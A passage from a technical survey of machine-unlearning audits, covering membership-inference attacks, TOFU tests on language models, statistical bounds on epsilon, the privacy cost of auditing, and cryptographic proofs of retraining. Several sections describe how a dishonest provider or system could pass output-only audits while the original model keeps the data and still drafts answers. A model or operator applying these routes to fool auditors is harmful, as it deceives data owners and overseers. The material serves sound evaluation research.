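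RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA tends to merge. The first, which matters for privacy, is whether forgotten examples look different from unseen ones *within* an unlearned model. The second is whether the unlearned model treats an example as a retrained model would. The distinction affects how to read the PaLM 2 results, because the models there that had never seen the test items had not gone through unlearning. An attack could succeed simply because a model gave every random string an abnormally high loss, even if forgotten strings looked just like new ones. That would show that the unlearned model was far from a retrained one, but an outsider could not use it to tell which strings the model had been trained on. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't have this ambiguity, because all their shadow models had unlearned something.

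An attack that needs little compute is enough for relative comparisons between unlearning methods. Hayes and colleagues found that the population attack and U-LiRA ranked the algorithms in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) reasonably uses this finding to justify simple attacks when measuring whether an add-on improves an existing method. But a patient needs to know how much influence their data still has, and the two attacks give different estimates of that.

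### What a failed attack means

An attack can seem to detect the forget set even in a model retrained without it. Researchers often test only one split of the data, and this error can arise if the forget set happens to contain easier images than the comparison set. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct for this by running the test twice, swapping the roles of the two sets the second time.

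Suppose an attack labels 60% of the images in set A and 50% of those in set B as "forgotten", only because the images in A are easier. The attack's apparent advantage is 10 percentage points when A is the forget set and −10 when B is. A retrained model learns from neither set, so it behaves the same way both times and the two advantages average to exactly zero. Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the averaged advantage of the best attack available, so a retrained model should score 1.

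On CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues measured scores of 0.993 for retraining, 0.888 for the best approximate method and 0.587 for a model that had unlearned nothing. A perfect attack would have brought the last score to 0. They attribute the gap partly to the weakness of existing attacks, and their experiments did not include U-LiRA. The swap fixes the score for retraining, but the score for a model that has unlearned nothing still depends on the attacker's skill, so a high score remains hard to interpret.

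Georgiev and colleagues point out that a model can also pass U-LiRA if unlearning damages it so badly that it guesses at random, because it then treats forgotten and unseen examples identically. Their measure, KLoM, compares the model's outputs with those of retrained models on forgotten, retained and unseen examples. The damaged model fails this comparison, but the tester has to retrain those models first.

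In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) reject the practice of treating a failed attack as evidence of forgetting. Conventional attacks learn to separate training examples from unseen ones, but unlearning may leave an example resembling neither group. The attacker's rule was never fitted to such examples, so its output on them is weak evidence. This objection is strongest against population attacks trained on retained and unseen data. U-LiRA and RULI, by contrast, build their shadow models with the unlearning algorithm, so they learn what unlearned examples look like.

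SMI replaces the attack with an estimate for the whole forget set. The auditor extracts the model's internal features for three groups of examples (known training data, unseen data and the forget set) and finds the share ρ for which

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) · training data + ρ · unseen data

The method produces a forgetting rate and needs no shadow models. Sun and colleagues report that the more accurate version took about 4 seconds, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes. But fully retrained models scored only about 90% to 94% when they should have scored 100%, so an auditor who measured 90% could not tell whether the hospital had retrained its model or left some of the data's influence in it. The estimate also needs about 20 examples per class and is weaker than membership inference on a single example, so it is poorly suited to one patient's request.

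The formula is also hard to reconcile with the objection that led to it. If unlearned examples can lie where neither group does, a mixture of the two groups will not describe them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumption can fail. When they faked unlearning with adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), the estimated share was far above 1, the maximum possible. They suggest treating such a value as a warning sign, though a more careful forger might avoid producing one.

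### Tests on language models

A language model can reveal the same fact in answer to many different questions, so testing one wording is not enough. Lizzo and Heck (2026) examined this in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, using translations of TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictional authors. TOFU's test, which measures behaviour rather than membership, statistically compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never learned the facts, and counts forgetting as successful if it detects no clear difference (p > 0.1).

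Lizzo and Heck used English text to remove facts from Llama 3, an open-weight model. The model then passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed it in Hindi script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. Bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the gap. A failed test shows only that the answers differ from the reference model's, and damage to the model's Hindi could also cause that. Removing the component of the parameters associated with one language mainly affected answers in that language, which Lizzo and Heck offer as further evidence that some of the knowledge is specific to a language. They tested one unlearning method in depth, on invented facts added by fine-tuning, and do not claim that real personal data from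 pre-training would behave the same way.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven unlearning methods on TOFU. Four of them (GradDiff, RMU, DPO and WGA) passed the forgetting test but failed a test of membership leakage, which looks for abnormal answers to questions about the forgotten data. As with the random strings in PaLM 2, a model's strange answers about one person reveal that someone removed that person's data. Three other methods passed both tests but removed too much of the knowledge the models should have kept.

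Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy in which the original model, which still contains the data, drafts each answer. The system compares how probable the draft is under the original model and under an unlearned one, and rejects it if the gap is large. It then suppresses the rejected words and drafts again until an answer passes. They report that this matches a retrained model on membership leakage and comes close to one on forgetting. By those measures, an auditor who saw only the outputs would conclude that the provider had removed the data, even though the model that learned it was still generating the answers.

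## Audits that give a statistical bound or a cryptographic proof

A statistical audit converts an attack's success into a number that can be compared with the ε on a certificate. Cryptographic proofs are instead used to check whether the hospital ran the algorithm at all.

### From attack accuracy to a lower bound

With δ = 0, a certificate limits a tester's accuracy A on a fair coin to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Solving for ε gives

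ε ≥ ln(A / (1 − A))

If a tester's true accuracy is 90%, ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A certificate of ε = 1 would then be false, because ε = 1 limits accuracy to at most 73.1%.

The tester can only estimate the true accuracy, which severely limits the bound. Suppose a tester makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials with unlearned models and 1,000 with retrained ones. At 95% confidence, the tester can conclude only that each error rate is below about 0.37%, so the bound is 5.6. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried a test of this kind with ten runs, even perfect guessing gave a bound of zero. Because every trial requires training and unlearning another model, they designed an audit that gets thousands of guesses from each model.

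### Guessing thousands of images at once

For the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the audit of an uncertified algorithm works as follows.

1. Set aside 4,500 images, a tenth of the training data, as candidates for forgetting.
2. Choose half of them at random. Train a model on these and the retain set, then unlearn the chosen half. The other half never enters training.
3. Inspect the unlearned model and guess which candidates were in the chosen half. The auditor makes 3,000 guesses, half of them "chosen" and half "not chosen", and abstains on the 1,500 images it is least sure about.
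4. Count the correct guesses, repeat with new random choices, and average the counts over ten runs.

The auditor uses 50 earlier runs to learn how to guess, fitting two Gaussians per image much as U-LiRA does. A hypothesis test then converts the average count into a lower bound on ε. For each value of ε, the test calculates an upper limit on the probability that any auditor could score this well if the algorithm's true ε were no larger. It rejects the value if this limit is below 5%, and the largest rejected value is the lower bound. A bad Gaussian fit makes the guesses worse but doesn't invalidate the test.

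The limit depends on M, the number of ways to choose half the candidates. Under a certificate with parameter ε, every unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model, so two unlearned models that started from different choices are within 2ε of each other. After seeing the model, an auditor can name the whole choice correctly with probability at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

With 20 candidates, there are 184,756 possible choices. An auditor who picks the correct one half the time has shown that ε is at least 6.06, whereas calling a single coin toss correctly half the time shows nothing. With 4,500 candidates, the number of possible choices has more than 1,300 digits, and even mediocre accuracy is extremely unlikely unless ε is large.

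Sarmasarkar and colleagues used this method to get a bound of 81.5 on ε for fine-tuning on the retain set. Their formula gives a bound that large when only about 66% of the 3,000 guesses are right. For a tester judging one image at a time, 66% accuracy would give an ε of about 0.7. The bound is much larger because a certificate covers forget sets of any size, so small leaks from thousands of images add up. It doesn't mean that anyone can identify a particular patient's X-ray with near certainty.

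### Results for certified and uncertified methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a small language model that was trained on Shakespeare and had to forget the lines of 33 of 300 roles. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three methods, with randomly chosen forget sets.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
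| Hessian-based correction | 142.5 | 4.18 |

They report that bounds for uncertified methods often exceed 50 to 60, which is true for the images but not for the text, where no bound was above about 16. Results also depended on which images the model had to forget. When the forget set and retain set came from largely different classes, the Hessian-based bound fell from 142.5 to 10.

The Hessian-based method has a certificate, but its proof requires a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have. After unlearning, the model still classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 51% of new ones. The audit showed that forgotten data can still affect a model when its provider relies on a certificate whose assumptions don't hold for that model. It did not find an error in the proof.

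The audit gave small bounds for two methods whose certificates do cover neural networks. Rewind-to-delete goes back to an earlier checkpoint, continues training on the retain set and adds noise. Model clipping limits the size of the parameters and adds noise at each step, then fine-tunes on the retain set. The bound for model clipping was about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the target ε to 100,000. A certificate that loose guarantees almost nothing, so it can't explain the low bound. Either the method removes far more of the data's influence than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. On one simple convex problem, where a tight audit should be easier, a method certified at ε = 10 still got a bound of only 2.5.

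The audit's settings also account for some of the contrast between the two groups. Under model clipping, a single image leaks too little for the auditor to beat chance, so the auditor used six batches of 750 images, which allow only 20 possible choices. By the same formula, guessing all six batches correctly in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2, compared with about 1,040 for perfect guessing in the audit of the uncertified methods. A result near zero still means that the auditor did no better than chance, but this version of the audit could not have produced a bound of 80.

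The test also assumes δ = 0, while both certificates allow a small positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derived a version for positive δ, but with 4,500 candidates it is useless even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A large bound from the test therefore doesn't strictly refute a claim with δ above zero.

### Why audits disagree about fine-tuning

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten methods on six datasets and concluded that fine-tuning can unlearn effectively. They agree with Sarmasarkar and colleagues that Hessian-based methods can fail despite a certificate, but the two audits seem to contradict each other on fine-tuning.

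The two groups probably set different standards. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count any statistical trace that appears when results are pooled over thousands of images. Ye and colleagues base their framework on "proof of ignorance" and avoid using retrained models or large numbers of shadow models. A model could plausibly pass such a test on each image and still allow 66% correct guesses in the pooled test. "Fine-tuning" is also an imprecise term, because its effect depends on the learning rate and duration.

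A third definition gives a different ranking. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, tests whether the unlearned model's outputs are closer in distribution to those of a retrained model or to those of the original. Fine-tuning and pruning failed this test, while training on random labels passed. Ribero used simplified implementations and warns against treating the results as a ranking for practical use. The test is relative because a strict comparison failed even properly retrained models, for example when the auditor's reference model was trained with a different batch size. A model can therefore pass while keeping some influence from the forgotten data, as long as its outputs are closer to the retrained model's than to the original's.

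Ribero's test needs a retrained model, which the hospital's auditor will rarely have. Without one, it is hard to know where to set the passing threshold. Yang (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained language models on invented facts and examined 45 combinations of model and random seed. One proposed certificate used a fixed threshold to check that a model had retained the facts it was supposed to keep. In 41 of the 45 cases, a model that had learned those facts and unlearned nothing failed the check. Yang recommends such tests only as an empirical screen for methods run honestly.

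### What an audit reveals about other people

So far the auditor could run the algorithm at will. An auditor checking the hospital's actual model may only be able to query it, and the hospital may not trust the auditor with its other patients' data. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) show in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that this concern is justified. They consider a provider that carries out only a fraction of the unlearning update, and an auditor that follows the rules but wants to find out who remains in the training data.

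Let α be the chance that the audit passes a dishonest provider, α′ the chance that it fails an honest one, and β the auditor's advantage over guessing when inferring whether a particular person is in the retain set. For convex models they prove that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′) − error terms

The number κ is large when the person's data pushes the model's parameters in much the same direction as the forget set does. An accurate audit then has to reveal something about that person. For example, if the forget set is one X-ray, the audit must test whether the model still depends on it, which is a membership question. The queries that answer this question will also be sensitive to a similar X-ray from someone else.

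For forget sets of up to a tenth of the data, Tang and colleagues put κ at 0.2 or more for the most exposed person. Ignoring the error terms, an audit with α + α′ = 0.1 then gives β of at least 0.18, enough to guess that person's membership correctly at least 59% of the time. Most people's data has little in common with the forget set, so the audit reveals much less about them. The error terms can also outweigh the rest of the bound, and Tang and colleagues treat the bound as showing that a leak exists, not how large it is. They found the same tension between auditing and privacy in experiments on neural networks, but did not prove it for them.

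The trade-off remains even if the answers are noisy, because noise also weakens the audit and the auditor can offset it by asking more questions. Restricting the auditor to harmless queries would require knowing which ones are harmless, which depends on who is in the retain set. But if the public can already query the model, an audit may reveal little more than a determined customer could learn.

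Tiwary and colleagues propose that the provider of a language model do the measuring, so that the auditor doesn't need this access. For each answer, the provider computes how much lower the average log probability per word is under the unlearned model than under the original. It then checks whether this gap separates the forget set from the retain set. Three of the eleven methods they tested often left too little separation, so they added a training step that widens the gap to a margin of 6. At that margin, the original model assigns each word of a forgotten answer, on geometric average, about 400 times the probability that the unlearned model does.

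This is weak evidence because the provider under suspicion produces the measurement and has trained the model to score well on it. The gap shows that a second model differs from the first, but in Tiwary and colleagues' system the original model still drafts the answers. On a benchmark of news articles, the full system raised the average audit score from 0.846 to 0.993 but lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.569 to 0.380. They also warn that anyone who obtained the parameters of either model might use the gap to extract the data people had asked to erase.

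### Checking internal representations

Because the provider controls the outputs it returns, a dishonest one can pass output-only checks without removing anything from the model. Ordinary unlearning can also unintentionally produce a model that passes these checks but retains information about the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports models that had low accuracy on the forget set and leaked little membership information in their outputs, but whose internal representations still held substantial information about the forgotten data.

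Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare the internal activations of the original and unlearned models. For each forgotten example they measure four changes:

- which units are most active;
- the direction of the activation vector;
- which reference examples are its nearest neighbours;
- how close it lies to other examples of its class, relative to what is usual in that model.

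The verifier takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained examples, since any update changes a model somewhat. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. A model passes only if at least two of the four measures show a clear difference. On average, the verdict was right 98.9% of the time for requests to remove a whole class and 94.9% of the time for individual examples.

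The main experiments on individual examples removed 10% of the training data at once. One patient's request would be far harder to check, because one forgotten X-ray and one retained X-ray allow only two ways to assign the labels, so no difference could be statistically significant. The test also detects change rather than removal, so an update could change the X-ray's representation considerably and still leave the model different from one retrained without that X-ray.

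Zhou and colleagues' method requires less access than checking the training log. Their verifier has no access to parameters or gradients, but it needs both models, the forget set, some retained data, and software that exposes the activations. They assume this software reports the activations faithfully and do not address whether the submitted model is the one in service. A hospital willing to deceive the auditor could try to exploit either limitation.

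### Proving that the provider ran the algorithm

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) assume that the provider is malicious. Their protocol uses a hash function and a SNARK. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same string. By publishing the hash of a dataset, a provider commits to that dataset and can't swap it for another later. A SNARK is a short proof that a program ran correctly on the committed data, and checking it takes much less work than rerunning the program.

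Whenever the hospital adds data, it proves that an agreed training program produced the new model from the new dataset. When a patient asks for erasure, the hospital proves that it ran an agreed unlearning program and gives the patient a proof that their record is not in the updated dataset. Because the hospital could put the record back the next day, the protocol also covers later updates. It uses a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would change every later one.

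The agreed program might not unlearn well. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented retraining, amnesiac unlearning, and a method that raises the loss on the forgotten data. A valid proof for amnesiac unlearning would show only that the hospital had run the algorithm correctly, and that algorithm is known to leave some of the data's influence in place.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol with linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks on small binary classification tasks. Proving the unlearning step added little to the work of proving training. But the hospital has to prove the training too, and these models are much smaller than the image classifiers in the experiments above, let alone a language model.

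*zkUnlearner* accepts only full retraining, which avoids the problem of a weak algorithm. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the claim is true. Commitments hide the model and the data owners' datasets. The provider also commits to a table of bits that switches off individual examples, features or classes during retraining. The dataset and the structure of the computation stay the same for every request, which saves work and hides how many examples the provider has removed.

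A provider could still run the proved computation on forged minibatches. *zkUnlearner* guards against this with a verifiable random function, which selects the minibatches unpredictably and lets others check the selection. Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the forgotten X-ray, so the provider must also prove how similar each example's gradient is to the forgotten X-ray's gradient. The protocol flags close matches, but two patients can have very similar X-rays, so a match does not prove cheating.

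Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol identifies each record by a unique label, so a hospital could enter the same X-ray again under an invented patient's name and still truthfully prove that the original record was gone. They treat this problem as out of scope. They suggest a public log of everything added to the dataset, but acknowledge that such a copy would be hard to distinguish from a real patient's similar data.

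Both protocols apply only to a committed model, so the hospital could answer queries with a different one. To rule that out, it would have to prove that the committed model produced each answer. Even then, it could keep the old model, or the X-ray itself, on a computer that no proof covers.
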